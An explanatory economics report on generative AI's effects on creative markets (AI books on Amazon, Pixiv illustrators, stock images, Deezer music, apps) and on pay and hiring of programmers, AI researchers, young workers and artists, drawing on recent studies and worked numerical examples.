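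Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of readers who had rated a book as a stand-in, adjusted to six years after release so that old and new books are comparable. Books with AI text got 61 per cent fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. Most of the gap comes from differences between the authors who use AI and those who don't. More than 40 per cent of releases by people who published their first book after 2022 contained AI text, against about 10 per cent for authors who had published before. Among those earlier authors, the more successful ones used AI less. But authors who wrote some books with AI and some without also got fewer ratings for the AI books, which accounts for a little over a third of the gap.

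The gap between AI and human books is also narrowing. In a sample made up mostly of established authors' books, a typical AI book got about 11 per cent as many ratings as a comparable human one in 2023 and about 22 per cent in 2025.

### Which books gained readers

When releases triple and most of the new ones are weak, the average book gets fewer readers. The 500th most popular book of the month can still be more popular than the 500th was before, because some of the extra books are good enough to rank that high. Reimers and Waldfogel found this pattern. Releases ranked below the top 200 in each category and month were more popular than before, but the top 200 were not. An earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, put the boundary at 100.

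A hypothetical book category illustrates the effect on concentration. Before AI, it has 1,000 new books a month. The top 100 sell 1,000 copies each and the other 900 sell 50 each. After AI, it has 3,000 new books a month. The top 100 still sell 1,000 copies each, the next 900 sell 60, and the remaining 2,000 sell two.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| New books | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Copies sold | 145,000 | 158,000 |
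| Copies per book | 145 | 53 |
| Share of the top 100 books | 69% | 63% |
| Share of the top 10% of books | 69% | 71% |

The 100 best-selling books now have a smaller share of sales, having lost some to books in the middle of the list, but the share of the top 10 per cent has risen because that group now contains 300 books instead of 100. When the number of products grows quickly, the share held by a fixed number of top sellers is therefore a safer measure of concentration than the share held by a fixed percentage.

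Readers' attention was already very concentrated. In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel report that the top tenth of releases in each category and month averaged 1,013 ratings, the next tenth 75 and the third tenth 24. The top tenth had about 90 per cent of all ratings. These figures pool books from 2020 to 2025, so they can't show whether AI has changed the concentration. Reimers and Waldfogel also estimate that the 100th most popular release in a category and month sells about 2,300 copies on average over five years, including some loans through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library. The 1,000th sells about 400 on average, but a typical book at that rank sells only 57. So the books that AI lifted in the middle of the list have readers, but few could support an author.

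Publishing a huge number of books hasn't led to success either. In eight smaller categories, the tenth most prolific author each year published about 20 books a year from 2015 to 2022 and more than 100 in 2025. One newcomer's 456 titles had 37 ratings in total.

### Established authors and the gain to readers

Authors who had published before 2023 released more books from 2024 onwards. A later revision, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, adds that their output of books without AI text held steady, so the increase came from books written with AI. The number and popularity of human-written books also stayed about the same. By these measures, AI books have so far added to the supply of books without replacing human-written ones.

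Estimates of how much readers gained have changed a lot. In January, Reimers and Waldfogel put the increase in consumer surplus, the difference between what books are worth to buyers and what they pay for them, at a quarter to a half. They compared a world in which every book was produced under the conditions of 2020 to 2022 with one in which every book was produced under those of 2023 to 2025. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) summarises the same comparison but puts the gain at about 5 per cent, or 10 per cent if releases stayed at their peak.

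The revised paper uses a simpler measure, which is how much less each year's new books would have been worth to readers without the AI ones. The estimates are 0.4 per cent for 2023, 3.3 per cent for 2024 and 7.2 per cent for 2025. The 2025 figure could be as low as 3.2 or as high as 9.8 per cent, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. These estimates replace the January figure, but they still show that readers' gain from AI books grew quickly over the three years, as the books improved and better authors began to use the tools.

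### Dilution among self-published novels

Chakrabarty and Liu studied the part of the market where AI-generated novels compete most directly with human-written ones. They took 14,419 genre novels (such as romance, crime and fantasy), nearly all self-published, that appeared on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and matched each book to daily sales data from a large publisher. None of the books included a notice telling readers whether AI had helped write them.

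| Share of the text that AI wrote | Share of books | Share of revenue | Share of the top 5% by early sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 73% | 73% |
| Up to a quarter | 17% | 16% | 17% |
| More than a quarter | 20% | 11% | 10% |

Books with more than a quarter AI text make up a smaller share of sales than of titles, but their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Chakrabarty and Liu also listed the 25 top-ranked books in each genre of their sample. By the end of the study period, 31 per cent of new entries to these lists had substantial AI text.

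The proportion of AI books here is much lower than the 60 per cent in Reimers and Waldfogel's data, partly because Chakrabarty and Liu left out books that had hardly sold. Fiction also contains less AI text than travel or computing books do.

Their most striking figures are the least reliable. The number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold in three years, while revenue grew only ninefold, so the average book earned less than half as much. But the sample contains no books from before 2023, so it starts almost empty and fills with aging books, which usually sell less than new ones. Suppose 1,000 books come out every quarter, and each earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every quarter after that. Even without AI, the thirteenth quarter would have 13 times as many books selling as the first, but only 3.4 times as much revenue.

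A second comparison avoids this problem by counting only what each book earned before release and in its first 90 days on sale. On this measure, revenue per book rose in 2024, then fell below its 2023 level in 2025. It fell in six of the eight genres, and in seven among books with no AI text, so weak AI books pulling down the average can't be the only cause. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared last and was least common, and where revenue per human-written book rose 35 per cent.

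This is the best evidence of dilution in any of these markets, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the fall. The study has no data from before 2023, so it can't show whether earnings per book were already declining, and readers may have taken to fantasy in those years. Chakrabarty and Liu call their comparisons associational. Their result is also in tension with the steady popularity of human-written books in the wider Amazon data. Both could be right, since their study measures revenue in a few genres, while the wider data count ratings across all of Amazon, including ratings from people who borrowed the book.

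Kindle Unlimited seems to make dilution worse. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, so an AI novel competes for the same loans as one by an established author. In genres with more titles in the scheme, the sales lead of human-written books over AI books was 8.5 percentage points smaller.

### New hits in a crowded market

A few AI novels have sold very well. In Chakrabarty and Liu's sample, readers spent $643,000 on the most successful one in its first year and at least $220,000 on each of the top 15. The highest-grossing pen name brought in $1.7 million from eight titles. Authors receive less than these amounts because Amazon takes a cut.

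Most authors who tried AI did not become more prolific. Of 824 who released a book with substantial AI text, 311 published more books a month afterwards than before. Among the 385 who went on to release more such books, the most productive quarter produced about 60 per cent of them. But the top earner had only eight titles, while another author had 456 titles and 37 ratings, which suggests that a few popular books earn more than hundreds that few people read.

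So AI has changed some of the names at the top of the lists, but neither study of books measures whether those names take a larger share of all revenue. If the 200 most popular releases have about as many readers as before while the middle of the list has more, the share of those 200 has probably slipped a little.

### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese site where people post drawings in the style of manga and anime. On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan released NovelAI, an image generator for that style, at prices from $10 a month. By November, about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4 per cent of new comics were, because the generators of the time couldn't keep a character looking the same from one panel to the next.

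In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) used this difference for a difference-in-differences study of about 675,000 illustrators and about 60,000 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch. The two groups had followed similar paths until then. Afterwards, illustrators' uploads fell by 10 per cent relative to those of comic artists.

| Illustrators | Change in uploads, relative to comic artists |
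|---|---|
| All | −10% |
| Those who mostly link to sites where they sell work | −14% |
| Most prolific 1% | about −15% |
| Between the top 1% and the middle | −7% to −10% |
| Less prolific half | +7% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped the less prolific half of illustrators, for example with first sketches, though they can't confirm this from their data. Because the busiest illustrators cut back most, human uploads became more evenly spread. Income didn't necessarily follow, since the illustrators who upload the most aren't always the most popular.

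Established creators rarely used the generator openly. Fewer than one in 200 illustrators switched to posting mostly AI pictures. Illustrators who joined after the launch made about 90 per cent of all AI work on the site. Those newcomers who specialised in AI work posted 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator.

Viewers' attention moved too. Pixiv users bookmark pictures they like, and bookmarks per illustration fell by about 30 per cent relative to comics. Viewers also bookmarked AI pictures. In the first three months after posting, an AI illustration received an average of 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for a human one.

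Much Pixiv art features characters from a game or series, so Kim and colleagues could also compare franchises with more and less AI work. Pictures from franchises that attracted many AI images, such as the game *Genshin Impact*, lost more bookmarks. The link between AI images and uploads pointed the same way but was weaker, and chance alone would produce one at least as strong about 7% of the time. The illustrators most exposed to AI responded by dropping the labels that AI pictures used most and drawing characters from more franchises.

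The study's data end in March 2023, so they cover only the first six months of a tool released in 2022. They show that AI-generated pictures can take attention from human-made ones very quickly, but not how far this shift has gone since.

### A stock-image market that let AI in

A larger test took place on one of the biggest stock-image platforms, which holds almost half a billion pictures and videos. In December 2022 it began to accept AI images as long as artists labelled them (Goldberg and Lam 2025, *Generative AI in Equilibrium*). It did not allow AI images of real brands because of copyright concerns, so searches for brands such as Starbucks serve as a comparison group for ordinary searches such as "tennis ball".

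The platform charges the same for every picture, and the artist gets 33 per cent of the price after deductions. AI therefore couldn't lower the price of individual pictures, and could harm artists only by reducing the number they sold. In the sample, 73 per cent of pictures had never sold.

Goldberg's latest estimates appear in the abstract of a talk in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026).

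| Effect of letting AI images in | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

Image sales clearly grew, whereas people might have bought the novels anyway. Buyers found more pictures that suited them, and the platform's market nearly doubled. But supply grew faster than sales, so sales per new image fell by about 23 per cent.

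Sales by artists working without AI fell by almost the same proportion as the number of those artists. Average sales per artist therefore barely changed, and the loss fell mainly on those who left. This comparison is rough, because each percentage comes from a separate estimate. It probably also overstates how well those who stayed did, because the abstract suggests that the weaker artists left. Their exit should have raised the average, so many who stayed probably sold less than before.

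The 2025 version of the study estimated smaller increases, of 78 per cent in images and 39 per cent in sales. Both versions may overstate the loss of human-made images in ordinary searches, because artists who lost sales to AI could have moved to pictures of brands, where AI was banned. That would have added human-made images to the comparison group.

AI made the greatest difference in small markets. Goldberg and Lam found that AI artists' entry was proportionally greatest in searches with few existing pictures, and that AI took over almost all production in some of these niches. Specialising may therefore protect artists less than they hoped, though the newer abstract also reports that artists working without AI responded by moving into less crowded niches. Artists had some protection in pictures of people, where a human-made image comes with the consent of the person in it, which may be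 hard to get for an AI likeness.

These figures show that AI spread sales over more artists, because the number of active artists rose by 47 per cent, but reduced the number who make a living without AI. The figures don't include the best-selling artists' share of sales.

### Songs that few people play

AI music has grown even faster than AI novels, but with far less success. Deezer, a French streaming service, began to detect fully AI-made songs in January 2025, when it received about 10,000 a day. By November it received more than 50,000 a day, or 34 per cent of all new tracks, according to Deezer (2025). In October 2026 it received nearly 90,000 a day, and AI songs made up more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to the company's announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

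AI-generated songs made up about 0.5 per cent of streams in late 2025, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, and make up 1 to 3 per cent now, so their share of streams has at least doubled in a year. But Deezer estimated that up to 85 per cent of the streams of AI songs in 2025 were fraudulent, typically produced by people who play their own uploads automatically to collect royalties.

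The fraud matters because most streaming services pay musicians from a shared pool, as AI Productivity's *Deezer* (2026) explains. Each song's owners get a fraction of the pool equal to the song's fraction of all streams:

$$\text{payment} = P \times \frac{s}{S}$$

Here $P$ is the pool, $s$ is the number of times people played the song and $S$ is the total number of plays of all songs. Suppose the pool is $1 million and there are 100 million plays, so a band with a million plays earns $10,000. Suppose also that AI songs get two million of the plays, and that 85 per cent of those are fake. If the service pays for every play, AI uploaders get 2 per cent of the pool, or $20,000. If it excludes the fake plays, as Deezer does, the uploaders get about 0.3 per cent of the pool, or about $3,000, and the band's payment rises to about $10,170.

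Because musicians are paid from a shared pool, AI songs that add plays without replacing any cut every musician's income by the same percentage. The split between musicians doesn't change, though stars lose more in dollars. If listeners play AI songs instead of particular human ones, perhaps quiet background music, the makers of that music bear the loss. AI songs get 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, so neither effect can yet have changed most musicians' income there by much.

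Deezer's figures may understate what AI music could do elsewhere, because the company works against it. It has kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations, where many listeners find songs. Listeners' taste may also protect musicians less than they hope. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), which covers a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, reports that 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-made songs in their playlists. Deezer's data show that 57 per cent of people do have some.

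### More apps, about the same number of downloads

Coding agents have made apps cheap to build as well. Sensor Tower, which tracks app stores, found that the number of new apps was up 84 per cent in early 2026, while downloads were nearly flat. If new apps as a group get the same number of downloads as before, each gets 46 per cent fewer on average. Catovic's model of builder saturation predicts this dilution, at least for the average app.

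Flat downloads are weaker evidence about income, since each developer may now build more apps. People may also pay every month for an app they downloaded once, so spending can grow while downloads stay flat.

The top apps' share of revenue, like the top books' share of readers, is easy to misread because many new apps will earn almost nothing. A growing share for the 1,000 highest-earning apps would be better evidence of concentration than a growing share for the top 1 per cent. It would still need to be compared with the years before coding agents, because a few large publishers already dominated the app stores.

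### From attention to income

Ratings, bookmarks and downloads measure attention, and creators differ in how they turn it into money. Illustrators on Pixiv sell monthly subscriptions there or on Patreon, draw commissions and sell printed books. Only about 2 per cent of illustrators mostly posted work with links to such sales, so for the great majority, losing bookmarks meant losing encouragement rather than income.

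For those who do sell subscriptions, income falls more slowly than attention. A hypothetical illustrator with 200 subscribers at $5 a month earns $1,000 a month. Each month a tenth of them leave and 20 new ones join, so the number holds steady. If 30 per cent fewer people notice her work and only 14 join each month, she still earns about $860 after six months, though her income is falling towards $700. A newcomer who starts with no subscribers earns 30 per cent less from the first month than she would have before the fall in attention. A flood of cheap work therefore at first widens the gap between people who already have an audience and people trying to build one, even if it later reduces both groups' income by the same proportion.

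Platforms' policies affect how far attention falls, and those policies differ. Pixiv restricted mass uploads of AI pictures in May 2023 and changed how viewers filter them. The stock-image platform labels AI work and lets buyers filter it out. Amazon limits how many books an author can upload in a day and requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text, but Reimers and Waldfogel point out that it doesn't tell readers.

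AI songs get at most 3 per cent of plays on Deezer, which labels them and doesn't recommend them. Novels with substantial AI text get about 20 per cent of sales in the sample from Amazon, which neither labels them nor keeps them out of its recommendations. This comparison can't measure the effect of the platforms' rules, because novels and songs differ in too many other ways and Deezer counts a song as AI-made only if AI made all of it. A cleaner test should come before the end of 2026, when Deezer plans to let users exclude all AI music from their searches. The number who do so will show how many listeners care enough about human musicians to act on it.

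## Pay and hiring in salaried jobs: software engineers, AI researchers and artists

Novelists and illustrators lose income as soon as people buy less of their work. Employers seldom cut existing employees' salaries, so in salaried jobs AI is more likely to change how many people companies hire and what they offer new staff. This section starts with programmers because they adopted AI early. Crane and Soto (2026) report in *AI and Coder Employment* that in early 2025 computing and mathematical jobs made up 3.4 per cent of the American workforce but accounted for more than a third of requests to Claude.

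### Three tiers of pay for programmers

The Economist's *The developing divide as superstar coders are raking it in* (2025) describes an analysis of American pay by Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, and Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data. It covered developers with at least five years' experience who had started their jobs between early 2022 and early 2025.

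| Employer | Typical (median) pay |
|---|---|
| AI labs such as OpenAI, and hedge funds such as Jane Street | More than $400,000 |
| Technology giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft | About $300,000 |
| Most other companies | About $180,000 |

These figures can't show whether AI has widened the spread, because they combine three years of recruits. They also group people by employer, so they can't show whether the best-paying companies attract the best programmers or pay a premium that any competent programmer would get if hired. Orosz says the top firms mostly recruit from one another, which makes it hard to get in.

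More recent pay records show little sign of a growing gap among ordinary employees. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data up to June 2026 from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, and covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Base pay after inflation followed a similar path in jobs with high and low AI exposure. For a time it rose somewhat faster for programmers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, perhaps because companies stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which raises the average even if nobody's pay goes up.

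But base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which are largest in the best-paid jobs. If pay in the top tier had risen faster than the rest since 2025, these records could easily fail to show it.

### What the largest packages show

In 2025 Meta was rumoured to be offering AI researchers pay packages worth $100 million. Lucas Beyer, who had just left OpenAI for Meta, publicly denied getting that much. One recruiter told The Economist that only a few hundred people in the world have the mix of mathematics, research and engineering skills needed to develop the most advanced models.

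The logo model can explain sums of this size without any gain from AI tools. Clara's pay above her outside option was the number of jobs she could do multiplied by her lead over the best designer left without work. For an AI researcher, the employer's computing budget replaces the number of jobs. Suppose she can get 0.1 per cent more useful work out of a company's computers than the next-best candidate could. That lead is worth $10,000 a year if the company spends $10 million a year on computing, and $100 million a year if it spends $100 billion.

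Alphabet planned capital spending on that scale for 2026, at $175 billion to $185 billion, nearly twice the 2025 figure, according to Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. No single researcher influences all of that spending, so a realistic calculation would need a larger lead or give a smaller sum. Zuhayeer Musa, a co-founder of Levels.fyi, made the same argument to The Economist, saying that leading AI firms see engineers as an investment worth tens of millions of dollars if they improve the use of computing that costs billions, while other companies often see programmers as a cost to cut.

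The researcher gets that money only if another company could also use her skill. If a company with a $100 billion budget were the only one that could, it could offer her slightly more than her next-best job pays and keep the rest. If a second company has a $50 billion budget, her lead over the next-best candidate is worth $50 million a year to that company, so the first company has to offer her at least about $50 million a year more than it would pay that candidate.

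The packages are therefore good evidence for the superstar effect in one small occupation, but they do little to show that AI tools multiply the pay of strong programmers in general. A researcher who wrote every line of code by hand would be worth just as much to a company with that budget. Large pay rises for the best programmers at companies that spend little on computing would support the wider claim. The packages may reward reputation as well as skill, since a few firms hire from each other and rarely consider outsiders.

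PwC reports a broader premium for AI skills. In 2025, jobs that asked for them offered 62 per cent more pay than jobs that didn't, up from 57 per cent in its previous report. According to a note to PwC's chart, the figure compares all the AI jobs in a sector with all the others, although PwC describes it as a comparison of similar roles. A hospital's machine-learning engineer would be compared with its porters, for example. Among freelance jobs on Upwork in the same field and month, hourly rates differed by only 1.5 per cent between jobs that asked for AI skills and jobs that didn't.

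### Which companies hire AI specialists

If a few companies can pay far more than the rest, they may end up with most of the talent. Li and colleagues tested this by using about 535 million employment records to trace moves between companies in the United States, Europe and South-East Asia from 2010 to 2022. They counted a move as an AI hire if the title or description of the person's previous job contained any of a list of AI terms.

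Among companies that hired at least one AI worker, the top tenth took 55.8 per cent of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0 per cent in 2022. For other workers the share stayed near 83 per cent, so AI hiring remained less concentrated than other hiring. Part of the rise in AI hiring's concentration may come only from the counting method, because the top tenth contains more companies once hundreds of newcomers each hire their first AI specialist.

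Li and colleagues also estimated how strongly past hiring attracts new hires, and this result doesn't have the same problem. In the United States, a company with ten times as many past AI hires as another could expect about 11 times as many new ones, compared with about nine times for other workers. The advantage of size was therefore slightly stronger in AI, though far from overwhelming.

The leading companies also changed often. In an average year, 73 per cent of the most central tenth of American companies in the AI network kept that position, compared with 91 per cent in the network for other workers. This turnover probably helps to raise AI specialists' pay, because new companies keep competing to hire them.

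The data don't include salaries, and they end before the bidding that The Economist describes. Their definition of AI work is also broad enough to put Walmart and General Motors among America's ten most central companies, so the data are of little use for studying the few hundred researchers at the very top.

### Tiny companies with large revenues

If AI tools multiply what one capable person can do, the clearest examples should be companies with a handful of staff and very large revenues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two recent papers suggesting that start-ups built around AI have fewer staff than other start-ups, and that a larger share of those staff are senior or technical. This is some evidence that AI lets each person do more, but it doesn't show how much the founders earn.

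Single success stories are much weaker evidence, even when their figures are right. Suppose 500,000 people use AI to start a business in one year, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of spectacular success. About ten will succeed spectacularly, and newspapers can write about them regardless of what happened to the other 499,990 or so founders.

Revenue per employee can also make a company look better than it is if the company buys in most of its work. A company with five employees and $50 million in revenue might spend $30 million on advertising, $12 million on AI and cloud computing and $5 million on contractors. Its revenue per employee would be $10 million, but only $600,000 per employee would be left for pay and profit.

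Larger samples have a selection problem too. PwC found that revenue per employee at companies in the industries most exposed to AI had grown by an average of 33.5 per cent since 2018. Among the most productive fifth, which PwC calls superstars, it had grown by 163 per cent. If both figures are simple averages, revenue per employee at the other four-fifths grew by an average of only about 1 per cent.

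This looks like a winner-take-most pattern among companies partly because PwC picked the superstars by their results, so they were bound to look far better than the rest. A company that outsourced its cleaners and call centres would also raise its revenue per employee without anyone becoming more productive. PwC started with companies that had at least $50 million in revenue and left out any that closed. The superstars' staff numbers grew by 44 per cent over the period, which doesn't suggest that they were replacing people with AI.

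Pay did diverge between these companies. Staff costs per employee rose by 68 per cent at the superstars and by 24 per cent across the group, which implies a rise of about 14 per cent at the other companies. As with the three tiers of programmers, employees' gains depended heavily on where they worked. A fair test of tiny companies would follow every business founded in a given year, including the failures, and compare founders' incomes with those of people who started businesses before 2022.

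### Fewer new programming jobs

Crane and Soto, economists at the US Federal Reserve, studied whether the trend in the number of programmers changed after ChatGPT's release. They used a monthly household survey and an official database that rates how important programming is in each occupation. Any change was hard to attribute to AI because software companies might have slowed down for other reasons, such as higher interest rates.

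To allow for this, they calculated how fast programming jobs would have grown if programmers' share of the staff in each industry had stayed constant. For example, if half of programmers work in an industry that grows by 4 per cent and half in one that shrinks by 2 per cent, the number of programmers should grow by 1 per cent. If it falls by 2 per cent instead, something has affected programmers in particular.

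By this method, programming employment has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before. After three years, there were roughly 9 per cent fewer programmers than there would otherwise have been. The method could miss AI's effect on whole industries, because it treats any slump in a software industry as a separate cause. Programmers may also have moved to other jobs, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the estimate misses people who left to work for themselves.

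Job adverts suggest a much steeper fall. The Economist reported that American adverts for software developers had dropped by more than two-thirds since the start of 2022. Both figures can be true because adverts reflect new openings, which were unusually plentiful in early 2022, while the total number of jobs also depends on how many people stay in theirs.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that layoffs are a poor guide to AI's effect. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and attributed the cuts to AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company had done so, and it accounted for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected. Companies may have reasons to leave the box empty. They also have little need to fire anyone,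 because they can shrink a team by not replacing people who leave.

Some employers seem to be cutting staff because of what they expect AI to do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 per cent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

When a company stops replacing people who leave, it mostly harms people who don't work there yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP records to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with different exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of these workers fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers the exposed occupations had at the start, they had 89 at the end, and would have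 had 110 if they had kept pace with the others. That is a shortfall of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent a year earlier.

The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations rose by about 10 per cent. Companies hired fewer young people, but young people did not lose their jobs more often than before, since departures fell as much in exposed jobs as in others.

The timing and pattern fit AI better than some other explanations. The gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out computer occupations or technology companies. It is largest in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, while young workers' employment held up in those where people mostly work through tasks with it. Remote work accounts for little of the gap in these data, though other researchers, using online professional profiles, think it accounts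 for much more.

Three other findings weaken the case, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report all of them:

- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates. Comparing occupations with a similar share of graduates cuts the estimated loss in the most exposed fifth from 18 points to 9. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or AI may be hurting them by doing what they learned at university.
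- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and have since fallen about 30 points relative to the least exposed. About 13 of those points only undid the boom.
- **National data.** Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth of jobs lost 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in a large government survey, where the true figure could be zero.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the last discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the government weights its survey. ADP's sample also leans towards large companies and exposed occupations. The safest reading is that young people have lost ground in exposed jobs at the employers in ADP's sample, probably in part because of AI. The 19 per cent figure probably overstates AI's effect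 on the whole country.

### France, Canada and Ireland

In October 2026 Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, a post for France's central bank, that companies which use AI heavily employ about as many people as would be expected from comparison with other firms. This result covers staff of all ages, and it is consistent with the American payroll data, in which total employment has also held up. Employment there grew by about 4 per cent in the most exposed jobs, against 6 per cent overall.

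French companies have cut hiring of young people, more sharply in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring in office jobs. Fewer people are also leaving their jobs, so hiring can fall without reducing total employment. Journal du Net adds that the jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate, which makes it hard to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work.

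A more serious challenge comes from Statistics Canada, which found little sign that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. A weak economy or a surplus of applicants can also cut youth hiring, so a fall in hiring is not by itself a sign of AI's effect.

An Irish government report found that AI had affected jobs mainly through hiring and entry, and had displaced few existing workers, according to Gizmodo. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain. The French Treasury concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and few firms use it much.

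### How fewer juniors could mean scarcer experts

Hiring fewer juniors today means fewer experts years later. Suppose a profession hires 10,000 juniors a year, and 6,000 of them become experts after five years and then work for another 30. The profession has 180,000 experts, with 6,000 arriving and 6,000 retiring every year. If companies start hiring a fifth fewer juniors, the number of experts stays the same for five years. After that, only 4,800 new experts arrive each year, while 6,000 still retire. The number of experts falls to 174,000 ten years after the cut and to 144,000 after 35 years, a fifth fewer than at the start.

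Companies may let this happen because each one pays for training that its competitors can use. Imagine a junior who earns $60,000 a year and does routine work worth $50,000 while she learns, so training her costs the company $10,000 a year. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, her work saves the company only $5,000, and training her costs $55,000 a year. Every company will then be tempted to skip the training and hire experts from other companies. Experts quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *How AI is closing the door on entry-level workers* (2026) warn of a "crisis" if the supply of future leaders breaks down.

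Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest why AI might replace junior workers but not experts. AI has learned from text, so it is good at tasks that rely on knowledge people write down and teach in courses. Experts also rely on knowledge from practice, mentors and repeated exposure to real situations, which is harder to put into words. In the ADP data, young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on taught knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that depend on practice. The pattern for young workers disappears when the researchers account for education, so only the pattern for experienced workers gives the theory much support.

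If the theory is right, existing experts could gain first because AI lets them do more, and later because fewer rivals follow them. This would concentrate rewards among older workers, even without superstars. But the shortage in the example takes 20 years to reach 10 per cent, and by then AI may be able to do much of the experts' work. AI could also help beginners learn faster, as it did for the customer-support agents who reached in two months the standard that usually took six. Higher pay for experts would give companies a reason to start training juniors again, though the new experts would arrive years after the companies needed them.

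Employers now ask for more senior skills in some junior jobs. PwC studied American adverts for entry-level jobs in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. Between 2019 and 2025, adverts asking for at least ten skills once expected only of senior staff, such as managing people, grew by 35 per cent, while the rest fell by 10 per cent. These adverts may not show that the work itself has changed, because an employer can ask for leadership skills in a job that needs none. In PwC's survey of chief executives, 49 per cent expected AI to reduce junior hiring over the next three years, compared with 12 per cent for senior hiring.

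### Jobs that get harder and jobs that get easier

AI can make jobs at every level harder or easier, depending on which tasks it takes over. PwC, which follows Autor and Thompson's framework, calls jobs that lose simple tasks "professionalised" and jobs that lose expert tasks "democratised".

| | Becoming more expert | Becoming easier to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of advertised jobs | 22% | 52% |
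| Examples | Radiologists, recruiters, air traffic controllers | Software developers, loan officers, finance managers |
| Growth in advertised pay, 2021 to 2025 | 37% | 26% |
| Growth in job adverts, 2018 to 2025 | 39% | 17% |

The remaining 26 per cent of adverts are for jobs with little exposure to AI. PwC's headline claim that pay grew "42%" faster in the more expert jobs comes from dividing their 37 per cent pay growth by the 26 per cent growth in the less expert ones. If both kinds of job had paid $50,000 in 2021, they would pay $68,500 and $63,000 in 2025, a difference of about 9 per cent. PwC gives growth rates for six countries but no salaries, so we can't tell from its figures which group pays more.

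Pay therefore moved in the direction the commodity case predicts, though it rose in both groups. The number of jobs did not follow the framework, which predicts more work where entry becomes easier. Child-care managers are an exception. AI helps them with budgets and regulations, and job adverts for them have grown by 111 per cent since 2019, while their pay has risen by only 8 per cent.

It is also hard to decide which group a job belongs in. PwC says spreadsheets took over the harder parts of bookkeeping, which would make the job easier to enter. Autor and Thompson, using the same theory, found that computers took over the simpler parts, which puts bookkeeping in the opposite group.

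PwC counts software development among the jobs that are getting easier to enter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect otherwise, because they think the barrier is judgement, not writing code. They point out that similar predictions about earlier programming languages, such as COBOL and SQL, did not come true. If PwC is right, companies should start to fill developer jobs with people from other backgrounds, at lower pay. So far they have mostly hired fewer beginners, and the pay of those they do hire has held up, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better.

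### Artists

Artists seem the most likely to lose income, since AI can now produce finished pictures, songs and stories. The economist Christos Makridis tested this in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2025). He compared American artistic occupations with high AI exposure to those with low exposure from 2017 to 2024, using employers' wage records and a census survey that includes freelancers. His article *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* gives exposure scores of about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for animators, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers.

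Makridis found little evidence that artists more exposed to AI had lost earnings. In the census survey, their earnings rose slightly in 2023 relative to other artists', and some of that gain had faded by 2024. Some estimates showed weaker job growth in 2023. Hours changed more clearly, as artists in exposed occupations began to work longer in 2022 and were still doing so in 2024. If their earnings barely moved, they were earning less per hour. AI can't explain the whole increase in hours, since ChatGPT arrived only at the end of 2022.

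The study also can't track people who leave the profession. An illustrator who quits to become a teacher no longer counts as an artist, so average earnings can hold steady while artists leave. The study's data end in 2024, before most of the recent improvement in AI video and music.

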